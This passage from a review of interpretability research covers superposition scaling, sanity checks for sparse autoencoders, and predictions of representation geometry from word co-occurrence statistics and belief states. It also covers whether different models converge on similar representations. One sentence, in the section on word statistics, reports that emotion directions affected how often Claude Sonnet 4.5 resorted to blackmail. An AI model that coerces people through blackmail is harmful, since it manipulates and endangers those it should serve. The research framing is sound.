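and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore cuts the first part of the loss by about 47 percent, close to the predicted half. (This exponent describes width, whereas the one that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from text describes the amount of data.)

These models are large for this field, but the overlap measurement reveals little about what training did, because random directions would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The loss exponent is better evidence, though wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth should separately affect the loss, and they expect it to matter more above 70 billion weights. Shi and colleagues add that measurements of the output matrix do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

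The prediction also depends on the toy model's details. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of about 1.3 in a related model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that the loss falls as 1/m only above a critical width. They trained toy networks on 10,000 equally common features, about 50 of which were present at a time. Narrow networks encoded some features and dropped others, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the width grew, the share of encoded features rose smoothly to 100 percent. The critical width was proportional to

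E · log(n/E)

where E is the average number of features present. For these networks the formula gives 265, multiplied by a constant of order one. Below the critical width, the loss came mostly from dropped features and improved slowly. Above it, the loss came from overlaps.

Even if the theory is right, it predicts an aggregate quantity and doesn't identify individual features. Liu and colleagues used tokens as their features, so they knew the features in advance. To learn whether a model encodes a place, a plan or a lie, researchers need a way to find features that nobody has already listed.

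### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, it may be possible to work backwards and find the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by running the toy model in reverse. It expands the activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

Training minimizes |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ. The second term penalizes activity, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each activation from few active entries of z, which researchers call latents. Each latent's column in D is a candidate feature direction, and researchers guess the latent's meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. Many newer designs limit the number of active latents directly.

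Early autoencoders for small transformers had latents that responded to DNA sequences or legal terms. Researchers have since trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of the Claude autoencoder's latents were ever active. Gemma Scope, a public collection, has more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. Researchers choose the number of latents, so that number does not show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues point to a warning in the Gemma Scope release that 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

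The latents do not always divide the activations sensibly. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may not activate on one such word because a latent for that particular word activates instead. An autoencoder design called Matryoshka reduced a measure of this problem from 0.49 to 0.05 in Gemma 2 2B, but explained two percentage points less of the variation in activations.

The latents also aren't necessarily concentrated on directions that affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for a cluster around one direction in which the activations varied a lot, although removing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Another autoencoder, trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations, used two latents around that direction.

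### Tests against random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features in artificial activations whose true features are known, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of which were present at a time. They matched the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders exactly, and the researchers also gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents.

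When all the features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other leading designs recovered almost none, despite explaining about two thirds of the variation. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variation, so a design can reconstruct the data well without finding the correct directions.

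Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, whose true features are unknown. In some of the autoencoders, the directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These restricted versions scored almost as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. For one design, a language model used short descriptions of the latents to predict when they would be active, and was right 88 percent of the time for the restricted version and 90 percent for the ordinary one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders themselves train in something like the kernel regime, reducing their loss through small adjustments to random directions.

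However, "close to random" is a loose restriction here. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoders could still learn a great deal.

Completely frozen directions are a cleaner comparison, and they did worse than trained ones on some tests. In one design, they explained 58 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for trained directions. In another, they scored about 0.6, compared with 0.73, on a test of editing single facts, such as the country a city is in. But frozen directions could do as well as trained ones when the test was to find a single latent that tracks a given concept, such as the language of a text. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will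 match a concept by chance, so that test is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The editing test is somewhat better evidence.

Autoencoders have also had mixed results in practice. Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 papers in which autoencoders generalized poorly or did badly in applications. They present their own results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

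### Curved concepts in pieces

Each latent has a single direction, but some concepts, such as the circle of months, seem to need several dimensions. An autoencoder could encode the circle with four latents, one for each compass direction, and combine at most two of them for any month. With twelve latents, one per month, it would need only one active at a time. The penalty on activity therefore favours splitting the circle into twelve latents.

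Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this kind of problem in Llama 3.1 8B. They first showed that the model's activations for concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures lie on curved manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces). Moving the activations along a manifold changed the model's answers smoothly, so the manifolds affect what the model does.

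They then trained five types of autoencoder on one layer. All five spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, although a small fixed group could in principle have reproduced it. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The autoencoders preserved the shape overall, but studying one latent at a time could not reveal it.

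Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several known failures. Two autoencoders trained on the same model may have different latents because they divide the same curve in different places. Strengthening a single latent may have erratic effects because it pushes the activations off the curve. If so, these failures come partly from treating each latent as a complete concept.

To put the pieces back together, they used the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. They treated each latent as a magnetic spin that is either up (active) or down (inactive), and estimated which pairs directly encourage or suppress each other:

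p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is +1 or −1, Jᵢⱼ is the interaction between latents i and j, and hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Groups of strongly interacting latents corresponded to temperature, colour and political bias. Another group encoded the degree of measurement error in scientific writing, which the researchers had not been looking for. They still call the method an unreliable workaround because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

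### Has the toy model been productive?

Lawrence Chan, who wrote *Quick Paper Review*, says in a reply to a comment that toy models of superposition have arguably been "more productive than all of deep learning theory". His evidence is that at least one frontier lab uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production, even though the mathematics behind them is much simpler than the theory of infinitely wide networks.

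This is a good argument that simple models can be useful, but the toy model deserves only part of the credit. Researchers had already proposed that word embeddings hold more features than dimensions, and sparse autoencoders draw on sparse coding, a method from the 1990s. The toy model added a clear demonstration that a trained network can use superposition, and an account of when it would. Using a tool in production also shows only that it helps with some task, and it could help even if its latents were not the model's real features.

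The opposing view is that researchers built the toy model's assumptions into the tool and then found them in its output. A sparse autoencoder describes any activations as sums of a few directions, whether or not the model organizes them that way. The work on curved concepts supports this objection for the assumption that features are one-dimensional. Separately, most of the autoencoders in the synthetic tests failed even when the assumptions were true.

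The objection is weaker for the assumption that features are independent, because Elhage and colleagues studied dependent features from the start. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlaps between features that often occur together can improve reconstruction instead of harming it. The features then form clusters and circles like those in language models. So the toy model can produce some curved arrangements when its data are more realistic, although the standard tools split such shapes into pieces.

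Some evidence for superposition does not rely on autoencoders. The directions for a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular in a few thousand dimensions. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment on the Pythia language models in which single neurons responded both to a compound word and to unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons' activations picked out one compound almost perfectly. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of superposition, though they did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

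The evidence supports the toy model's basic claim about overlapping directions better than it supports any particular list of features. This limits how far researchers can test the newer theory. Guo and colleagues suggest checking more of their predictions in language models with sparse autoencoders, but those predictions depend on how many features exist and how many are present at once. An autoencoder cannot give an independent measure of either number, because its designers choose the number of latents and control how many are active.

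## Geometry predicted from data statistics and found in language models

In a paper published in February 2026, Karkada and colleagues calculated from text what shape certain representations should have, whereas researchers who use sparse autoencoders search a trained model for features. The paper is the most direct test so far of whether a physics-style theory can predict what a language model represents.

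### The shapes to explain

Researchers had found other shapes in language models besides the circle of months. Historical years lie along an open, rippled curve that bends through many dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the dates of events and the coordinates of places. The same shapes kept appearing in models of different designs, and nobody had a general explanation.

Karkada and colleagues studied word embeddings, which give each word a single fixed list of numbers. The best-known method, word2vec, learns only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The circle of months, the curve of years and the readable coordinates also appeared in these embeddings, so a model does not need attention or dozens of layers to produce them.

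### From word counts to embeddings

Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear within 16 words of each other, with nearer pairs counting more, and let P(i) and P(j) be their overall frequencies. The theory uses a normalized co-occurrence matrix:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

An entry is zero if the two words appear together exactly as often as they would by chance. If they appear together twice as often, the entry is 0.67, close to the natural logarithm of 2.

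Training word2vec roughly amounts to choosing embeddings whose dot products match M as closely as possible. The best d-dimensional embeddings use the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how strong that pattern is. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its number in the corresponding eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. Levy and Goldberg connected word2vec to a similar matrix in 2014, and a 2025 paper by Karkada and others worked out the version used here.

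Korchinski and colleagues had already used this result to explain analogies. In many word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If gender and royalty influence word counts almost independently, each produces its own pattern in M, and the four words form a parallelogram. The time of year leads to a different shape because it varies continuously, while gender has two values in this model.

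### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same value of M as November and December. Physicists call this translation symmetry. It holds fairly well in real text. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, one average value for each interval accounts for 87 percent of the variation in M across pairs of months, according to *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

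Write C(d) for the value of M when two months are d months apart. Multiplying the matrix by a wave with k cycles per year gives

Σ C(d) cos(2πk(m + d)/12) = λₖ cos(2πkm/12), where λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12)

and both sums run over all twelve intervals. The sine terms cancel because C is the same forwards and backwards in time. The result is the original wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector. This works for any C. The word counts only determine the strength of each wave, λₖ. The embedding of month m is therefore

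√(λ₁/6) · [cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)], √(λ₂/6) · [cos(4πm/12), sin(4πm/12)], and so on

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle once a year, and the second pair traces one twice a year. Plotting the first circle with a coordinate from the second pair as height gives a saddle shape, which researchers call a Pringle.

Karkada and colleagues found that the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the interval. They measure time so that a year has length 2, and let the association shrink as exp(−distance/σ), adding the contributions from earlier and later years. With many evenly spaced points, the variance of the n-th wave is then

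aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)

For σ = 1, this gives 0.184 for the circle and 0.049 for the second wave, or 27 percent as much. (With exactly twelve points, the figure is 29 percent.) Other values of σ give different shapes:

| σ | Time for the association to fall by a factor of 2.7 | Second wave's variance, compared with the circle's | Third wave's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 months | 79% | 58% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 months | 47% | 25% |
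| 1 | 6 months | 27% | 12% |
| Very large | – | 25% | 11% |

A clean circle appears because the association between months fades slowly as the months get further apart. If only adjacent months were associated, the fast waves would be nearly as strong as the circle.

### Open curves and readable coordinates

Years do not wrap around, so the waves no longer have to fit a whole number of cycles. With σ = 1, the slowest wave completes about 65 percent of a cycle between the first year and the last, which leaves the curve open. The faster waves are the ripples in this curve. Plotting any two of the waves against each other should give a Lissajous figure, the looping curve drawn by a pendulum swinging at different rates in two directions. Karkada and colleagues found these figures in Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020. The figures had kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry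 breaks down because so many articles discuss those years.

The theory also explains why probes work. A probe for the year has to combine waves into a straight line. In the simplest case, one wave leaves 39 percent of the variation unexplained and ten waves leave 6 percent, so this squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves. For a map, which has two dimensions, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of components, so halving it should take about four times as many components, compared with twice as many for a timeline. Karkada and colleagues confirmed the timeline rate in Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020.

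### The comparison with Gemma

Karkada and colleagues prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B with text such as "The month of the year is April" and recorded its activations at the last token. The activations for months formed a closed loop and those for years an open curve, much as predicted. The researchers had estimated the kernel's width from Wikipedia counts, so they did not adjust the predicted shapes to fit Gemma.

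The evidence for Gemma is less precise than the tests on embeddings because it consists of plots of the shapes and of the similarities between words. Even for embeddings, the theory usually gets the relative strengths of the waves right but not their absolute size. The simple version of the theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

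Gemma also has structure that the theory does not predict. It reads years one digit at a time, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts patterns that vary slowly across the map, such as a gradient from one coast to the other. Karkada and colleagues found similar patterns in word embeddings, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a 308-million-weight model that turns whole sentences into vectors. But they chose the kernel for the states by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

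Word embeddings have only one vector for "May", which has to cover both the month and the verb, and this pulls it off the circle of months. When Gemma's prompt is only the word "May", the distortion persists through all the layers. When the prompt mentions months, the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses this context to determine which meaning applies. The theory does not describe this process, which accounts for much of what a transformer does.

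### Removing the month pairs

Karkada and colleagues then removed the statistics that seemed to produce the circle by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together only by chance. They recomputed the embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. In 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their embeddings came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

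The information survives in other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, suppose that each word i has a peak season tᵢ, and that its frequency at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) · [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

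so co-occurrence depends only on the interval between the two words' peak seasons. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption before, now follows from the fact that both words depend on the time of year. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects a pattern that thousands of other entries support.

Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because they have no season. The result also depends on compression, because embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would disappear.

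This is good evidence that the circle reflects a season shared by many words, not just sentences that list the months. But the researchers edited a matrix, which is cleaner than deleting sentences from the text, and did not retrain a language model, so it is unknown whether a transformer would keep its circle after the same treatment.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane) extends the argument to any group of symmetries. A group is a set of transformations, such as shifting every month by one, that can be combined and undone. If these transformations leave the co-occurrences unchanged, the embeddings must consist of the group's basic patterns, which are waves in the case of shifts around a circle.

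In music, the relevant transformations are moving every chord up or down and swapping major chords with minor ones by inversion. Storan and colleagues counted chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Symmetry under these transformations accounted for 82 percent of the structure in the counts, and the leading pattern in the resulting embeddings was the circle of fifths. The same circle appeared in ChordBERT, a transformer with fewer than five million weights.

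Their test on stars used a much larger model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, had asked models with about 100 billion weights which objects are close together in the night sky. In all but one of the models, a linear probe recovered a map of the sky from the activations. The typical error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees for objects not used to fit the probe, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich described the representation as a sphere.

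If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, a sphere is the simplest part of the predicted shape. The basic patterns on a sphere are called spherical harmonics. There are three of degree one, which give an object's position on the sphere, five of degree two, which vary twice as fast, and seven of degree three. Storan and colleagues looked for these in published activations from Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. Its four strongest components were mostly of degree one (the extra one mainly distinguished stars from constellations), the next four were mostly of degree two, and degree three came after that. Five of the seven models they examined had this order.

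Predicted and actual positions matched closely for degree one, with an average cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the researchers shuffled the objects. For degree two, the average cosine was 0.73, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. However, the angle between two objects explained only about half of the variation in how similar their activations were, so the model also encodes other things about them.

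The link to training text is weaker. Storan and colleagues could not count words in Mistral's training data, so they searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which objects close in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. Embeddings from these four books placed the objects roughly on a sphere, with a cosine of 0.55 against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Since they selected the books for having part of the required structure, this shows that some text could produce the sphere, but not that such text did produce it in Mistral. The general Wikipedia sample, with 130 times as many words, had no detectable trace of the sky, presumably because names like Mercury and Leo usually refer to something else.

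### Hierarchies

Karkada and colleagues noted that their theory did not explain hierarchical concepts, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Three months later, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explained much of this structure. Nava and Wyart took a tree of concepts from WordNet, a dictionary that records which concepts are kinds of others, and found that M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words on the tree.

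Take a tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the two branches at any fork leaves all distances unchanged. Each eigenvector must therefore either treat the two sides of a fork alike or give them opposite signs. With the rate of decay that Nava and Wyart measured, the strongest patterns are:

| Pattern | Variance, compared with the strongest |
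|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 100% |
| Plants against animals | 78% |
| Flower against tree | 52% |
| Bird against fish | 52% |

Broad distinctions come first, much as the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues learned the strongest distinctions in their data first. Nava and Wyart confirmed this pattern in word embeddings for many small trees. They also found it in the vectors that Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, uses to score each possible next token. Each token has one fixed vector in the model's weights, so this test provides little evidence about how the model handles a hierarchy in context.

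Nava and Wyart's result bears on how to interpret geometry in general. Park and colleagues had found that the direction from "animal" to "bird" is nearly perpendicular to the direction for "animal" itself. They explained this arrangement as useful because it lets a model change the kind of animal without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart reproduced the near-perpendicular directions from co-occurrences alone. A model may well use the arrangement, but its presence is not evidence that it developed because it was useful.

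### How much do word statistics explain?

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much of a language model's geographical information is already available in fixed word vectors. He fitted the same kind of probe to several sets of vectors for the places Gurnee and Tegmark used. GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, has one vector per word, so he averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name. He also used vectors trained on the links between Wikipedia articles, which include a separate vector for each place.

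| Source of the vectors | Variation explained (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km |

Fixed associations can therefore account for most of what a probe finds, especially once it is clear which place a name refers to. Most of the transformers' remaining advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location of the places in the correct country would explain at least 96 percent of the variation. Within countries, even Llama's probe ordered places poorly. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the fitting data, none of the probes could place it.

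This supports the view that statistics of text shape these representations. It also weakens the case for treating a readable map as evidence of something closer to a world model. But Llama's median error is less than a third of the article vectors' error, so something in its larger training data or its processing of context makes its map more precise.

Barenholtz found the same for representations that matter more for safety. Researchers had reported directions for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories that never named the emotion. On similar stories, averaged word vectors predicted the character's emotion with 41 to 51 percent accuracy, compared with 8 percent for a random guess among the twelve emotions. The Claude researchers also found that these directions influenced the model's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail, a finding that word vectors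 cannot reproduce.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

A transformer also keeps track of where it is in a text, so statistics about pairs of words cannot fully explain its geometry. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) developed a theory of this tracking. They assume that the text is generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states and produces a token at each step. Predicting the next token well requires estimating which state the model is in.

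One of their examples endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Its hidden state is whichever of the three comes next. Before seeing anything, a reader should give each state a probability of one third. Suppose that the first digit is 1. It is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as a random digit that happened to be 1, so the probability is two thirds that a random digit comes next and one third that the fixed 0 does. If the next digit is also 1, it must have been the random one, and the reader knows that 0 comes next. In general, the updated belief is

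η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where η lists the probabilities of the states, and T(x) contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing token x.

When a process has three states, each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For some processes, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated one such fractal, trained a small transformer on the process, and fitted a linear map from 64 activations to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal in detail. When the researchers shuffled which belief was paired with which text, the mapped activations collapsed to a point.

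Another of their processes produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. No pair of digits is correlated, so a co-occurrence matrix would contain no information. The transformer still encoded the 36 possible beliefs, spread across its layers. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token predictions. The model therefore keeps distinctions that affect later tokens but not the next one.

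These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Text would require so many states that a model could not give each its own dimension. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied how a model might compress them. They ran five three-state processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Tracking all 243 combinations of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10, two per process. In a four-layer transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance, and the five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces.

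The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the processes separately lost useful information. The transformer's representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions early in training, and only later expanded to recover that information.

### Belief geometry in natural text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the two lines of work closer to real language. Jerpelea used Gemma 2 2B to generate about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on this text, without giving it the directions or the ring.

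A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 58 percent of the time, while an ideal reader with full access to Gemma's probabilities would do so 76 percent of the time. Jerpelea then averaged the model's activations for each of the eight directions. The averages lay on a ring in the right order, but this could have been an artefact, since a model that retains information about the last few tokens will mix each direction with its neighbours. When Jerpelea restricted the averages to text before the first change, the ring was no longer visible in the two strongest components.

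It was still there in weaker ones. A circle in the correct order accounted for 38 percent of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders did. The effect is modest, because an arbitrary order accounts for 29 percent on average. But in a control model whose training text jumped between the directions at random, the correct order did not stand out from the others. So the order in which hidden states follow each other can shape how a model represents them, even in fairly natural text.

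Finding such structure in an existing language model is harder, because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of autoencoder latents whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did, while none of three random groups passed. Editing the activations gave further supporting evidence for only one candidate, which seemed to track whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

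### A theory of data or a theory of learning?

The commenter on *Quick Paper Review* who attributes the missing complexity to the data compares theories of learning to the physics of single neurons, which neuroscience needs but which leaves most of the brain's complexity unexplained. Lawrence Chan replies that the data's importance was already clear in 2016, when researchers showed that networks can fit random labels. The same networks generalize well on real data, so a theory of generalization must refer to the data. He adds that the learner also matters, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. He says Simon and colleagues regard the two kinds of theory as complementary.

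The work on geometry supports this last view, though the data contribute more. The circular arrangement of months follows from a symmetry in the text and appears in models as different as word2vec and Gemma. Small networks that learn modular addition also represent numbers as waves, but in these networks the symmetry comes from the task.

The learning process determines which patterns in the data a model keeps and in what form. Word embeddings keep the strongest patterns, which is why the circle survived the removal of the month pairs. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that perfectly predicts the process with uncorrelated digits but does not encode the beliefs linearly. The data alone therefore do not force a linear representation, so gradient descent must be biased towards one. The early drop to 10 dimensions is another bias of the learning process, since it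 happened even when the data required more dimensions. Theorists can derive such biases from the training equations for word embeddings, but have only observed them in transformers.

A theory of this kind also needs the model's training text, which developers of frontier models do not usually publish. Outsiders therefore have to assume that Wikipedia or a few astronomy books resemble it. The symmetries also cover only special families of words. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these words are symmetric, and they acknowledge that many families will have no such symmetry.

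### Predictions and explanations after the fact

Karkada and colleagues explained the circle of months and the maps of places after others had found them, so the match with Gemma is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. It still supports the theory, because the kernel came from word counts, which left little room to adjust it to fit the result. Their new predictions, about Lissajous figures and probe error, held when tested in word embeddings.

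The higher harmonics of the night sky are the best example of a new prediction about a large language model. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had already collected the activations but described only the sphere. Storan and colleagues knew from the theory what else to look for. However, they estimated the kernel from the activations, so they predicted the shapes of the patterns but not their strengths.

Shai and colleagues calculated their fractal before looking for it, and Jerpelea chose the ring before training the model. They could do this because they controlled the process that generated the text. A comparable test on a frontier model would use counts from its training data to predict the shape of a representation that nobody has yet examined. The developer would have to run the test or give others access to both the data and the activations.

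## Comparisons of representations across trained models

Outsiders rarely have a frontier model's training data, but they can check whether models trained by different developers on different data end up with similar representations. If the representations are similar, many details of design and data cannot matter much to what a model represents, and a theory that omits those details could still describe its representations. Physicists call this kind of independence from detail universality.

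*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the representations themselves converge. The waves that different networks use for modular addition support the weak version. The debate below is mostly about the strong version.

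### Magnets and fluids

When water boils under high pressure, the liquid and the vapour have similar densities. At a certain critical temperature, T_c, the difference disappears. Just below that temperature, it shrinks roughly as

(T_c − T)^0.33

A magnet also loses its magnetization at a critical temperature. If its atoms can point only up or down, the magnetization shrinks with the same exponent. In both systems, getting ten times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the shrinking quantity, although water molecules and magnetic atoms have little in common. The exponent depends only on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions of space and the range of the forces. Renormalization explains why the other details don't affect it.

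Simon and colleagues see universal behaviour in deep learning as good news for theory, because it suggests that a simple explanation may exist. In one of their examples, two image generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The comparison with critical points is only an analogy so far. Nobody has shown that trained networks sit near anything like a critical point, or identified the few features that determine what they represent. Nor do we have a shared number to predict, comparable to the exponent 0.33. Simon and colleagues also mention convergent evolution, in which species that face similar problems find similar solutions, as an apt analogy. This analogy fits the current evidence better, since it leads us to expect resemblance but not exact agreement.

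### Measuring agreement between two models

Researchers compare two models by giving both the same inputs and checking whether the models represent the same inputs as similar to each other. They cannot compare the models neuron by neuron, because the models may have different numbers of neurons and use them differently.

Suppose three models each place four pictures along a line:

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Neighbour overlap with A | CKA with A |
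|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 0.88 |

Neighbour overlap is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. In this example, k is 1. The dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in model A but the car in model B. The other three inputs each have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 0.75. For unrelated models, the expected overlap is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. With four inputs, that is about 0.33.

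Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the distances. For each model, it subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the dot products between the results for every pair of inputs. The score is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. Model B scores as almost identical to A because only the dog has moved, and only slightly. Model C has all the same neighbours as A but scores lower because its distances are different, so whether B or C is more like A depends on the measure.

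### Do better models agree more?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues started the current debate by arguing that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training methods and datasets. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. The paper then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. For each picture and its caption, it found the 10 nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured how many were the same. It took the highest score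 over all pairs of layers.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Similarity was also higher for CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, and it rose when the captions were more detailed.

The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

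### Correcting for chance

Larger models can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons:

- **Width.** For unrelated representations, the expected CKA is roughly r/n, where r is the number of dimensions over which the activations effectively spread. With 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.1 if r is 100 and 0.3 if r is 300. Wider models often have a larger r.
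- **Depth.** Two models with 24 layers each offer 576 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 576.

To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the highest score each time. They used the top 5 percent of these scores to set a threshold τ, and rescaled the real score s:

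calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As ability increased, the models in a pair shared more neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the original claim, since models with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

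The correction may distort the trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the chance level of CKA differs between layers. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the ones that match best. If that chance level rises quickly with model size, subtracting it can reverse a real trend. In three LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion weights, they found that calibration changed the correlation between CKA and size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of taking the maximum, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four model families.

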